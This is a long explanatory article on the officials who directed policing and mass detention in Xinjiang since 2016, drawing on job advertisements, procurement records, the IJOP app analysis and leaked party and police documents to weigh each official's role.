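# The officials who directed policing in Xinjiang: Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan, Chen Mingguo and their successors

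## Who commands the police in Xinjiang, and who has held the posts since 2016

Xinjiang is a region of about 26 million people in the far north-west of China. Its largest ethnic group is the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. In May 2014, after a series of deadly attacks that it blamed on separatists and religious extremists, the Chinese government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in the region. From 2016 the regional authorities built a system of mass surveillance and detention aimed mainly at Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The Chinese government describes the policing as counter-terrorism and the detention sites as vocational education and training centres.

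Chen Quanguo headed the Communist Party in Xinjiang from 2016 to 2021, and Zhu Hailun was his security chief. Wang Mingshan and then Chen Mingguo led the regional police, and each later held Zhu Hailun's former post. The full succession includes three Chens, three Wangs and two Zhus, so full names are needed to tell them apart.

### The chain of command

The Communist Party directs the government at every level in China, so the most powerful person in Xinjiang is the party secretary, who outranks the chairman of the regional government. By custom the chairman is Uyghur, while the party secretary has almost always been Han, China's majority ethnic group. The party secretary leads the standing committee, the small group of senior party officials that governs the region.

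The Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which ranks below the standing committee, is the party body that supervises the police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. Because judges answer to the same body as the police, courts have little room to check the police. The Commission's secretary normally also sits on the standing committee, so he helps make the decisions he then carries out.

The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau runs the police force. The Bureau also answers to the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing. Each prefecture and city likewise has its own party secretary, commission and police chief, and officers can be promoted from one level to the next.

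The Bureau has two top posts because the party keeps its own committee inside every large government body. The director holds the government post and runs the force from day to day. Wang Mingshan and Chen Mingguo were also vice chairmen of the regional government while they were directors. The party secretary leads the Bureau's internal party committee, which settles policy and senior appointments. Often one person holds both posts, as Zhu Changjie did when Chen Quanguo arrived. In early 2017 the party split them. Wang Mingshan became director, and Huo Liujun, a deputy chief of the Bureau since 2015, became party secretary. Huo outranked Wang for the first two years of the mass detentions, until Wang took over the party post as well in April 2019.

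A second police force, that of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, works outside this line of command. The Corps is a state economic and paramilitary organisation, which the central government founded in 1954 to settle former soldiers, farm the land and guard the frontier. It has its own police because it governs its own territory, including whole cities, where it also runs the courts and the prosecutors' offices. The regional party secretary is over both forces. The official biographies in *新一届新疆维吾尔自治区党委常委简历* (2026), from the daily paper 新京报 (Beijing News), list the present regional party secretary, Chen Xiaojiang, as also first party secretary and first political commissar of the Corps. He Zhongyou, one of his deputies in the region, is the Corps' party secretary and political commissar. Chen Quanguo held the same regional and Corps posts as Chen Xiaojiang, which put both police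 forces under him, while the director of the Bureau had only one.

The party secretary answers to Beijing, where the party's Central Committee appoints and removes him. While Chen Quanguo held office, it was already in question how much of the policy began with him. Jessica Batke, in ChinaFile's *Central and Regional Leadership for Xinjiang Policy in Xi's Second Term* (2018), left open whether he had devised the harsher measures or was "simply the most ruthless tool by which to implement them". In either case, Batke argued, he was the logical endpoint of the direction that party policy had already taken. She also saw no sign that the new leaders and reorganised party bodies of 2017 and 2018 would change the policy's content or tone. A list of posts can establish who had the authority to give or pass on an order at a given date, but not how much of the policy began with Chen.

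### The posts and their holders

| Post | Official | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party secretary | Chen Quanguo | August 2016 | December 2021 |
| | Ma Xingrui | December 2021 | July 2025 |
| | Chen Xiaojiang | July 2025 | in office |
| Secretary of the Commission | Zhu Hailun | May 2016 | January 2019 |
| | Wang Junzheng | early 2019 | 2020 |
| | Wang Mingshan | September 2020 | early 2024 |
| | Chen Mingguo | 2024 | February 2026 |
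| | Wang Gang | February 2026 | October or November 2026 |
| | Nie Zhuang | by 23 November 2026 | in office |
| Director of the Bureau | Zhu Changjie | in office in 2016 | February 2017 |
| | Wang Mingshan | February 2017 | January 2021 |
| | Chen Mingguo | January 2021 | unknown |
| Party secretary of the Bureau, as a separate post | Huo Liujun | early 2017 | April 2019 |

Accounts differ on whether Wang Mingshan took over the Commission in September 2020 or January 2021. September is better supported, because the Chinese press was already naming him as the Commission's secretary on 30 September 2020. In January 2021 he gave up the Bureau, and his seat as vice chairman of the regional government, to Chen Mingguo. The later date probably comes from confusing the two moves. If September is correct, Wang Mingshan ran the police and headed the body that supervises them for about four months.

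### Four careers

The United States has imposed sanctions on Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan and Chen Mingguo. The four reached their posts by different routes, and only Chen Quanguo came to Xinjiang directly as its party secretary.

**Chen Quanguo** spent most of his career as a general administrator. Born in 1955 in Henan, in central China, he served about three years in the army, joined the party in 1976 and studied economics at Zhengzhou University. He ran a county in Henan from 1988 and became a vice governor of the province in 1998. In December 2009 he moved to Hebei, the province around Beijing, as acting governor, and in August 2011 to Tibet as party secretary. There he introduced the street-corner police posts he later built across Xinjiang.

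Chen Quanguo became party secretary of Xinjiang on 29 August 2016, the first official to have held that post in both Tibet and Xinjiang. Xinjiang's party secretary ordinarily had a seat on the Politburo, the party's ruling group of 25, so the move made him likely to join it, and he did in 2017.

Ma Xingrui replaced Chen Quanguo in December 2021. By the following June, Chen Quanguo was deputy head of the party's central group on rural affairs. Amber Wang, in *Sanctioned hardline former Xinjiang chief Chen Quanguo moves to rural affairs role*, quoted the Beijing analyst Wu Qiang, who expected it to be his last job and called it "not a rise, but also not a denial of his works in Xinjiang". Some observers had once thought Chen Quanguo might reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top leadership body. Wu also thought Chen Quanguo's removal from Xinjiang pointed to a change of policy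 under international pressure, but this is one analyst's inference, and the new appointment alone is weak evidence for it. Wu was right that the job would be Chen Quanguo's last, as the party congress of October 2022 left him off the Central Committee and he retired.

**Zhu Hailun** knew the region far better than his superior. Born in 1958 in Jiangsu, on the east coast, he arrived in Xinjiang in 1975, when the party was sending young people from the cities to work in the countryside. He went to Kargilik, a county in Kashgar prefecture in the Uyghur south. He became fluent in Uyghur and stayed in Xinjiang for the rest of his career. He held party posts in Kashgar and then in Hotan, another southern prefecture, which he led from December 2003 to October 2006.

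Zhu Hailun ran the Commission twice. His first term began in 2006 and ended in September 2009, when the party put him in charge of Urumqi, the regional capital, after that summer's deadly ethnic riots. He became a deputy party secretary of the region in the spring of 2016 and returned to the Commission in May. Chen Quanguo arrived three months later and inherited him as security chief. In January 2019 Zhu moved to the regional legislature as a vice chairman of its standing committee, a post he held until February 2021.

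**Wang Mingshan** is the career policeman among them. He was born in 1964 in Gansu, the province east of Xinjiang, and studied radio at Xinjiang University. In 1986 he joined the police in Ili, a prefecture on the border with Kazakhstan, where he was deputy police chief by 2000 and chief from 2004. He became police chief of Urumqi in December 2009, three months after Zhu Hailun became the city's party secretary.

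Wang Mingshan worked under Zhu Hailun for most of the next decade. In Urumqi he was first police chief and then, from April 2015, a deputy party secretary of the city and head of its political and legal affairs commission. In November 2015 he became executive deputy secretary of the regional Commission, and six months later Zhu Hailun took charge of it. When Wang Mingshan moved to the Bureau in February 2017, he was still one step below Zhu Hailun in the chain of command. They had worked together for years before the mass detentions began, though their posts alone do not show how they dealt with each other. In early 2024 Wang Mingshan left the Commission for the same kind of seat in the regional legislature that Zhu Hailun had taken.

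**Chen Mingguo** was the last of the four to reach the top of the Xinjiang police. He became director of the Bureau and a vice chairman of the regional government in January 2021, so he served under Chen Quanguo for less than a year. He succeeded Wang Mingshan at the Commission in 2024, and by the time he left that post he was also a deputy party secretary of the region, according to Caixin Global's *China Names New Security Chief for Strategic Xinjiang Region* (2026). Zhu Hailun had held both posts under Chen Quanguo. These dates matter for the evidence against Chen Mingguo because Bureau orders from 2017 and 2018 were issued under other directors and party secretaries.

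### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Chen Xiaojiang replaced Ma Xingrui as party secretary of Xinjiang on 1 July 2025. Ma, a former aerospace engineer, had previously headed China's space agency and governed Guangdong, a rich southern province. Cui (2025), in *Chen Xiaojiang replaces Ma Xingrui as Party chief of Xinjiang*, an article in the state-run China Daily, credited Ma with a focus on development and opening-up and did not mention policing. The party promised Ma another appointment, but its discipline investigators later opened a case against him.

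His successor, Chen Xiaojiang, began his career at trade newspapers for the power and water industries. He later rose to deputy head of the party's anti-corruption agency, then directed the National Ethnic Affairs Commission. From 2022 he was the second-ranking official in the United Front Work Department, the party body that deals with ethnic minorities, religious groups and others outside the party. Like Ma Xingrui, he had never been a policeman before he took command of the region's police.

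The Commission has had two new secretaries since then. Wang Gang, aged 52, appeared in the post on 9 February 2026. He too was an administrator, who had managed personnel until 2012 and then led the trading town of Horgos on the Kazakh border, the oil city of Karamay and the prefecture of Aksu. Caixin Global noted that he was the youngest head of any such provincial-level commission in China.

He lasted about nine months. On 17 July he and Chen Mingguo both still spoke at a meeting of the regional leadership, according to *人事观察｜医学博士出身 新疆副主席凯赛尔·阿不都克热木跻身党委常委* (2026), a personnel report on the website of the business magazine Caixin (财新网). On 23 October the regional party elected a new standing committee of 14 members, one fewer than before, and neither man was on it. Wang Gang was still secretary of the Commission at the time, as Caixin reported in *人事观察｜新疆党委换届 喀什书记等新晋常委* (2026).

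One of the two newcomers to the committee was Nie Zhuang, then party secretary of Kashgar prefecture. A month later he had replaced Wang Gang as secretary of the Commission. The regional party newspaper gave him that title when it reported that he was in Hami, a city in eastern Xinjiang, on 23 November, explaining the latest party plenum to front-line police and local officials. *新疆维吾尔自治区党委政法委书记调整* (2026), on the Beijing Daily's website 京报网, relayed the newspaper's report. His official biography of 23 October did not yet list the post, so he was appointed between those two dates.

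Nie Zhuang's appointment put a former police official in charge of the Commission again. 新京报's *聂壮已任新疆维吾尔自治区党委政法委书记* (2026) records that he was once executive deputy head of the Bureau and deputy secretary of its party committee. He took over Kashgar in 2022 and kept that post when he became a vice chairman of the regional government in February 2025. He presumably served at the Bureau before 2022, but the dates are unclear, as is whether he served under Wang Mingshan, Chen Mingguo or both.

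It is also unclear what became of Chen Mingguo and Wang Gang, who left the leadership between 17 July and 23 October. Press coverage of the new committee gave no reason for either departure and mentioned no new post for either man. Officials drop off such lists when they transfer or retire, as well as when they are investigated, so the two men's absence is not evidence of wrongdoing.

The Bureau's current director is also unknown, as is the date Chen Mingguo left the post. The October biographies of the 14 standing committee members do not list the Bureau among their offices, so the current director is probably not on the committee, which governs the region.

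## What public records show about policing under Chen Quanguo

Chinese authorities published a good deal about policing in Xinjiang as they expanded it. They advertised police jobs and invited bids for equipment on open websites, and state media praised the results. Outsiders have used these records to date and measure the expansion, and to compare it with what Chen Quanguo had done in his previous post.

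### Tibet, 2011 to 2016

Chen Quanguo took charge of Tibet in August 2011, three years after riots in Lhasa, the region's capital. Within two months he began setting up convenience police stations, small street-corner posts staffed around the clock. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy towards ethnic minorities, traced the programme in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo* (2017). By August 2012 Lhasa had 161 stations, none more than 500 metres from the next, and by 2016 Tibet had more than 700. The region advertised 12,313 police jobs between the autumn of 2011 and 2016, over four times as many as in the five years before.

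Each station serves one cell of a grid. In grid policing, the authorities divide a town into small cells and assign police and other staff to watch each one, using cameras and police databases. Beijing had already tried this in 2004, and Chen Quanguo added the dense network of stations.

He also had neighbours watch each other. *Chen Quanguo*, a profile on the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba, describes a "double-linked household management system" that he brought from Tibet to Xinjiang. The authorities there put families into groups of ten and asked them to inform on one another, according to *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs*, an opinion piece on the website of the Tibetan government in exile.

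### The same methods in Xinjiang

Chen Quanguo's predecessor, Zhang Chunxian, had already enlarged the Xinjiang police. *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (Zenz and Leibold, 2017) records that the region began putting an officer in every village in 2012 and hired its first staff for grid patrols and for watching video feeds in 2014. Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras by 2016. *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz, 2018), written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, reports that the city also had 6,281 grid cells and an estimated 86,000 people working in them.

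Chen Quanguo introduced convenience police stations to Xinjiang after he arrived in August 2016, ordering their construction across the region. By March 2017 there were an estimated 7,300, and in the centres of Urumqi and Kashgar one stood every 300 to 500 metres. They were bulletproof concrete buildings, called "convenience" stations because they offered passers-by umbrellas and phone chargers. On an inspection tour in February 2017, Chen told the officers to respond to any sign of trouble in under a minute.

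Measured per head, Xinjiang nearly matched Tibet's five-year recruitment drive in one year. It advertised 394 police posts per 100,000 people in Chen Quanguo's first year, against 400 over his whole time in Tibet. It also had more stations, about 323 per million people against 216. (The Jamestown Foundation article gives these last two figures as "per 100,000", and others have repeated the mistake, but the number of stations fits only "per million".)

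This match is the best public evidence that Chen Quanguo shaped the policing himself. Tibet and Xinjiang each built the same kind of police station, and staffed it through the same kind of hiring drive, within months of his arrival. Barry Sautman, a specialist in Chinese ethnic policy, told the South China Morning Post that the hiring of assistant police in Xinjiang echoed Tibet, and that Chen had probably shaped how officials carried out every policy there.

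### Counting police jobs

Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force, but since 2006 it has advertised public jobs online. Zenz and Leibold gathered the advertisements from hundreds of local websites and added up the security posts. To avoid counting a job twice, they compared notices, checked the posts' identification numbers and dropped notices that re-advertised unfilled posts. Their totals leave out the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence.

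Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security posts in Chen Quanguo's first twelve months, compared with 64,505 in the decade to the summer of 2016. An earlier count by the two scholars put the first-year figure at 90,866, but it left out advertisements for fewer than 50 posts, which may explain the difference.

About 86 percent of the new posts were for assistant police, contract staff with little training who patrol, man checkpoints and check phones and identity cards. Most of the jobs required only a middle or high school education. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar, 83 percent of those hired were Uyghur, though this was not a representative sample. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold 2020), a later article in The China Quarterly, argued that the jobs were themselves a means of control, because they gave poorer Uyghurs a good wage for policing their own people. Zenz also cited several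 reports that superiors had threatened to send assistant police to re-education camps for trying to resign.

Not all of the advertised posts were filled. In a sample of recruitment drives for assistant police, the authorities filled 86 percent of the posts in 2016 but only 63 percent in 2017, when there were far more to fill. Zenz and Leibold assumed that 75 percent of all police posts advertised since 2008 were filled, and estimated that by 2017 Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 people, against 212 nationally. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* calls this estimate conservative. It depends on a guess about the size of the force in 2007, but if the police had filled only half of the posts, Xinjiang would still have been well above the national rate.

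The spending figures are weaker evidence. Zenz and Leibold reported that the public security budget rose 356 percent as part of the response to the 2009 riots, but did not state which years they were comparing. Investment in information technology doubled to 10.1 billion yuan between 2013 and 2014 and reached 13.6 billion in 2016. The government planned 24 billion for 2017. This category covers all telecommunications and software, so only part of the money paid for surveillance. Much of the growth also came before Chen Quanguo took office.

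### How the IJOP picks people out

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police data system that combines records on residents and flags people for investigation. Work on it began before Chen Quanguo arrived. In March 2016 the state-owned military contractor CETC announced it had won a government contract for a program to collate data on people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. A CETC subsidiary supplied the IJOP, and the Bureau began posting procurement notices for it that August. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch assembled this account in *China* (2018), its first report on the system.

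Human Rights Watch then obtained the 20 November 2017 version of the phone app through which officers use the IJOP. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app, and *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports the results. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officers but not how the central system worked.

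The IJOP gets its data in three ways. Cameras, checkpoints and petrol stations record where people and vehicles go, and some checkpoints also copy the identifying codes of phones without their owners' knowledge. Government databases supply records on health, banking, car ownership and other matters. Officials enter the rest by hand, including a person's height, blood type, religious practice and contacts abroad. The system links all this data to the person's identity card number.

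When the IJOP flags something as abnormal, it sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or their family and picks an explanation, often from a fixed menu.

| What the system flags | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Whether the person has bought appliances, is renovating, farms, or has tools with no reasonable domestic use |
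| A phone, identity card or car that has gone "off-grid" | Why the system lost track of it |
| A car whose registered owner is not the person buying its petrol | Why the two do not match |
| A stay abroad that is "too long" | The country, the reasons and the person's contacts there |
| A relative who has a new phone number | Why the relative obtained it |

In each case the officer also reports whether the person seems suspicious or needs further investigation. Officers look for any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. When the system flags someone at a checkpoint, the app gives one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Officials are supposed to follow up leads the same day, and the app scores them on how well they complete their tasks.

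Some of these investigations ended in detention. Two people told Human Rights Watch that they had seen the IJOP generate lists of people for the police to round up. An official social media post said the authorities had used the IJOP to analyse disloyal local officials and then sent them to a county "Occupational Skills and Education Training Center". Leaked police bulletins that emerged later give numbers for such cases.

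Much of the system appeared to Human Rights Watch to run on fixed rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. A police researcher described a similar approach in a data project in Kashgar prefecture. If a farmer who normally bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would visit, and they would lower the alert level if they found nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch could see little machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data for itself. However, some of the cameras and the app can recognise faces, which does involve learned models. The central system, which Human Rights Watch could not examine, may also carry out more advanced analysis.

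Zenz thinks official accounts at the time overstated the technology, because the work still depended on large numbers of people to watch screens and scan phones. According to the opinion piece on the exile government's website, a predictive model is worth building only if its owner cares about avoiding mistakes, and a state that detains people on such a scale does not seem to.

The Bureau managed the IJOP, and one of its units joined CETC and others in founding a research laboratory in Urumqi in 2017. People outside the police also supplied information to the system. From 2014 the authorities sent about 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit households regularly. In October 2016, two months after Chen Quanguo arrived, they began a campaign called "Pair Up and Become Family", which required officials to stay regularly in the homes of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The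 officials watched the families and entered what they learned into the IJOP app and similar apps. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse to host them.

### The government's case

The Chinese government defends these measures as counter-terrorism. It says it arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, and notes that no attacks have been reported since 2017. The threat was real. In 2013 and 2014 attackers drove a car bomb into central Beijing, stabbed travellers at Kunming railway station and bombed a market in Urumqi, where 43 people died.

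The timing fits this defence only in part. Reported attacks in Xinjiang became fewer from mid-2013, though some of the deadliest came later. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Chen Quanguo Appointed New Xinjiang Party Secretary* noted that Zhang Chunxian was already taking credit for a decline when he left. The last major attack killed 50 people at a coal mine in September 2015, eleven months before Chen Quanguo took over. Smaller attacks continued for a time. In February 2017, attackers with knives killed five people in Pishan, a southern county, before police shot the attackers. The authorities often suppress such news, but Zenz and Leibold doubted that they could have hidden a major attack completely. The new stations may well have helped to prevent attacks, but the decline began under a much smaller police force, so the quiet since 2017 does not show that the larger one was necessary.

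The breadth of the measures is harder to reconcile with counter-terrorism. Only about a third of the police posts advertised in 2016 and 2017 were in areas where Uyghurs made up 40 percent or more of the population. The authorities collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65. The IJOP searched for violent videos and for the families of suicide bombers, but most of what it flagged had no clear connection with violence, and Human Rights Watch concluded that stopping terrorism was not its central goal. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that the authorities had used American technology to track and grade virtually all Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Estimates of the number of people in the re-education camps reach a million, more than 70 times the government's count of terrorists.

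The government's own tenders fit poorly with its claim that the camps were vocational schools for people who might be drawn to extremism. A Jamestown Foundation list of bids from 2017 includes a "transformation through education" centre in Kashgar prefecture that needed a surrounding wall and a monitoring system, and a "centralized closed education training center" in the north. The IJOP app listed "subjected to political education" next to "subjected to criminal detention" as a reason why someone's identity card could no longer be tracked. Some teaching did take place. Auelhan, a former detainee whose account appears in the Transnational Institute's *From Xinjiang to Mississippi* (2021), spent 437 days in five facilities and said that the training lasted one week.

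### Under Chen Quanguo's successors

Policing became less visible under Ma Xingrui. The fullest account comes from Zhang Yabo, a Han Chinese former policeman who served in Hotan, in the Uyghur south, and fled China after resigning in late 2023. Zenz interviewed him for a 2026 article in Foreign Policy, *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*. Other witnesses told Zenz that Ma had ended the most conspicuous police tactics and relaxed some controls for a time. But Zhang said that in early 2023 local officials received quotas for detaining Uyghurs for up to 15 days. He said they met the quotas by searching the past ten years of residents' lives for offences as small as missing a flag-raising ceremony. Zhang is one witness from one prefecture, though Zenz checked his service record and heard of similar detentions in Urumqi.

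The state was still buying surveillance equipment in Xinjiang well after Chen Quanguo left. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found plans in government documents from 2024 and 2025 for data centres that store and process surveillance data. A 2024 contract for a vocational school belonging to the Corps specified facial recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a second C4ADS study, which searched 112,077 procurement records from Xinjiang dated September 2020 to April 2025. The study found 368 contracts that contained at least two terms typical of digital surveillance, and police bureaus were the buyers in 55 of them, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). These are probably undercounts, since the authorities may not publish their most sensitive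 contracts.

There is less evidence about policing since Chen Xiaojiang took office in July 2025. *China* (2026), an August statement by Human Rights Watch, says that mass surveillance continues and that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison, although some camps appear to have closed. It is unclear whether the police still use the IJOP or have replaced it.

### Offices and names

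Job advertisements and tenders identify the office that is hiring or buying, but seldom the official who made the decision. In 2017, for example, the police bureau of Shawan county issued a procurement notice with a long attachment describing the surveillance technology it wanted and its reasons for buying it. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) published the attachment. The notice is good evidence of what the county police were planning, but not of who in Urumqi had told them to do it.

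Unlike the other officials, Chen Quanguo publicly put his name to the policy. He ordered the stations and, on 17 August 2017, issued a directive calling for round-the-clock surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". The case against Wang Mingshan in these records rests on the post he held. The Bureau ran the IJOP while he was its director, and the app that Cure53 reverse-engineered dates from nine months into his term. But the Bureau had begun buying the system before he arrived, and Huo Liujun still outranked him there.

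Zhu Hailun supervised the police throughout this period, but advertisements and tenders cannot show what instructions he gave them. The public record on Chen Mingguo is even thinner, because the hiring drive and the 2017 app both came before he took over the Bureau. Many of the later purchases date from his time in office, but a police bureau's contract from those years is not evidence that he approved it.

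## What leaked party and police documents show about each official

Between 2019 and 2022, journalists and researchers published internal party and police documents that name the officials behind particular orders. Some of the documents record what the officials told their subordinates in private. The China Cables are mainly evidence about Zhu Hailun. The Xinjiang Papers and the Xinjiang Police Files are mostly evidence about Chen Quanguo and Xi Jinping, China's leader.

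### The China Cables

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published six documents that had reached it through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. Five are party documents from 2017 marked "secret", the middle of China's three secrecy levels. The sixth is an unclassified court judgment against a Uyghur man.

The longest document is a nine-page telegram from November 2017, in which the Political and Legal Affairs Commission told local authorities how to run the re-education camps. Zhu Hailun, then the Commission's secretary, approved it, and his name appears at the top. The anthropologist Darren Byler goes through its 25 points in *A Xinjiang scholar’s close reading of the China Cables* (2019).

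Many of the rules were meant to prevent escapes. Staff had to double-lock the doors of dormitories, corridors and floors, leave no blind spots in the video surveillance, and watch detainees in class, at meals and in the toilet. Detainees could leave only for illness or other "special circumstances", and only under escort. Police were not to carry guns into the detainees' area. Zhu called the work "highly sensitive", so staff could not bring in phones or cameras, and nobody was to compile important data about the camps.

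To be released, a detainee had to stay at least a year, reach the least strict of three security levels and score well enough on a points system. The IJOP also had to show no new problems, and county and prefecture officials then reviewed the case. Three to six months of job training followed, then a job. Local police were to keep the person in sight for another year.

The telegram is better evidence of what Zhu ordered than of what happened in the camps. Some former detainees said they got out in less than a year, and many families never received the weekly phone calls the rules promised. Byler thinks Zhu encouraged staff to abuse detainees, because the rules forbid attacks on staff but set no limit on the force staff could use. An instruction to increase punishment for bad behaviour gives this reading some support. But the rules also forbid "abnormal deaths" and require food checks and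 disease control. They clearly show that Zhu was running a system of imprisonment, but not that he ordered torture.

James Mulvenon, who authenticates classified Chinese documents and works for an American intelligence contractor, told ICIJ that the papers matched every official template he had seen. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, two people who had seen Zhu's signature before were certain that the signature and handwriting were his. This is weaker support, because ICIJ did not name them and heard from them only through its sources. Better support came later from a county police force's instructions for guarding a camp, written in early 2018. They cover every occasion for escape that the telegram lists, as Zenz (2022) points out in *The Xinjiang Police Files*.

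### One week of detentions

The China Cables also include four short bulletins from June 2017 about the IJOP. A command set up by the regional party committee issued them, and each has a handwritten instruction from Zhu at the top.

The most detailed document is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). On 19 June, Zhu inspected work on the platform (IJOP) in Kizilsu, a southern prefecture, and asked the regional authorities to send the prefectures more IJOP data. Over the next week, the system gave officials in Kizilsu and three other southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The command then reported what happened to them.

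| | Four prefectures | Kashgar only |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the IJOP, 19 to 25 June 2017 | 24,412 | 16,354 |
| Sent to re-education camps | 15,683 | 11,165 |
| Held in criminal detention | 706 | none listed |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 1,033 |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 4,156 |

Nearly two-thirds of the people flagged were sent to a camp, 22 times as many as were put in criminal detention. In the English translation, the figures for the four outcomes add up to 419 less than the total flagged, and some of the prefecture figures are garbled, though Kashgar's add up exactly.

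Officials chose among criminal detention, a camp, holding for questioning, and "prevention and control" based on how many labels the IJOP had attached to a person and how serious they were. The command mentioned prosecutors and courts only in connection with evidence of crimes.

The bulletin treated leaving people undetained as a failure. Some had moved away, died or let others use their identity documents, and officials found government employees and university students "difficult to handle". In a note dated the same day, Zhu told the prefectures' party secretaries, security chiefs and police heads to check more intensively and report back.

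Other bulletins show that officials could send people to camps without finding evidence against them, if they could not rule out terrorism. Bulletin No. 20, dated 29 June, reports that the command used the IJOP to screen 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Zapya and picked out 40,557 who belonged to suspect groups and had several "harmful" labels. Local officials were to check them one by one and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to "concentrated training". Bulletin No. 2, dated 16 June, applied the same test to people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality or obtained papers at Chinese embassies.

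The bulletins are the strongest evidence against Zhu. They show that he knew how many people the camps took in each week and that he pressed for more checks.

### The Xinjiang Papers

Eight days before the China Cables came out, Austin Ramzy and Chris Buckley of The New York Times reported on more than 400 pages of internal documents, now known as the Xinjiang Papers. An unnamed Chinese official had leaked them, hoping to stop Xi and other leaders from escaping blame for the mass detentions. In 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, received the full text of 11 documents. Scholars spent months checking them against other sources, according to the Washington think tank CSIS.

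The papers include secret speeches that Xi gave in 2014, more than two years before Chen Quanguo arrived in Xinjiang, so they document a more senior level of leadership than the China Cables do. After the attacks of that spring, Xi called for a struggle against "terrorism, infiltration and separatism" and told officials to show "absolutely no mercy". He compared extremism to a virus that would need a period of painful treatment, and said that "education and transformation" should continue after people left prison.

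Chen Quanguo appears in the leaked papers as the official who turned the crackdown in Xinjiang into mass detention. He told officials to prepare for an "obliterating offensive" and to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". The second phrase set no clear limit on whom to detain, and officials applied it to people who had grown long beards, studied Arabic or given up smoking and drinking.

The papers also include a speech in which Zhu called terrorist attacks in Britain a "warning and lesson" and blamed them on a government that put human rights above security.

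The papers also record that the party removed and jailed Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand, a county in Kashgar prefecture, after he released more than 7,000 people because he thought the detentions had gone too far. The state-run China Daily reported in 2018 that he had lost his post for bribery and abuse of power, which may also be true. Either way, other county leaders could see the risk of releasing detainees.

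### The Xinjiang Police Files

In 2022 Adrian Zenz published tens of thousands of files that an anonymous hacker had taken from the police computers of two counties, Konasheher in Kashgar prefecture and Tekes in Ili. The files run to the end of 2018 and include more than 5,000 photographs of people the police had brought in, 2,884 of them confirmed detainees. Zenz calculated from the spreadsheets that more than 12 percent of ethnic minority adults in Konasheher, roughly 23,000 people, were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2017 and 2018. The IJOP had flagged just over 10,000 of them for detention or a closer look.

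The important files on Chen Quanguo are transcripts of two speeches. On 28 May 2017 he scolded the Kizilsu police for being too soft when they arrested people for re-education. He said police should treat them like serious criminals and handcuff and blindfold them, with shackles "if needed". Police were to shoot dead anyone who ran even a few steps to escape. Chen called the camps humane because they had air conditioning and daily meat. But he did not want to let people out, saying that some might not have changed "even after 3 or 5 years" and that those released would cause trouble.

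He gave the second speech on 18 June 2018, during a visit by Zhao Kezhi, the national minister of public security. He said guards must open fire if anyone moved to attack a detention site. The security forces, he said, should kill first and report afterwards if anyone challenged the authorities as rioters had in Urumqi in 2009.

Chen Quanguo's demands reached the local police quickly. On 30 August 2017, in a speech included in the Xinjiang Papers, he called for the "absolute security" of prisons, detention centres and camps. The next day the Ili prefecture police issued a plan to carry out "the spirit" of that meeting, with detailed rules on hoods and shackles. Zhu's November telegram opens with almost the same phrase. The longer security plans for the Konasheher camps repeat the phrase and attribute the requirement to Chen by name.

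Under those plans, if a detainee tried to escape or made trouble, guards were to seal the camp and send in an armed squad. The squad was to shout a command, could then fire a warning shot, and was to shoot dead anyone who still disobeyed. Zenz found no instruction to try to wound people instead. The police in Tekes planned for assault rifles and a machine gun. Chen had said much the same in May 2017, so the plans probably go back to him. Neither his remarks nor the plans are evidence that guards shot anyone.

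The speeches are plain Word files without stamps or letterheads, so they are easier to fake than Zhu's telegram. Zenz checked the 2018 speech against a public report that gives the same date and title, and against a separate transcript of what Zhao said during his visit. The photographs are harder to fake. Zenz matched 209 of the identity numbers to outside records, and *Der Spiegel* used satellite images to locate the Tekes detention centre shown in one of the pictures. Thirteen news organisations carried out their own checks. Zenz concedes that someone could plant false documents to discredit research on Xinjiang, but thinks only the Chinese government could have produced so much material of this kind.

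### Beijing's denial

The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" and said there were no such documents or orders. It told The Guardian that the centres existed to prevent terrorism and that the trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed". It also said trainees could go home regularly, which Zhu's telegram did not allow.

A spokesperson for the regional government called The New York Times's report on the Xinjiang Papers "completely fabricated". Geng Shuang of the foreign ministry accused the newspaper of "clumsy patchwork and distortion", which reads more like a complaint about how it used the documents than a claim that they were forged.

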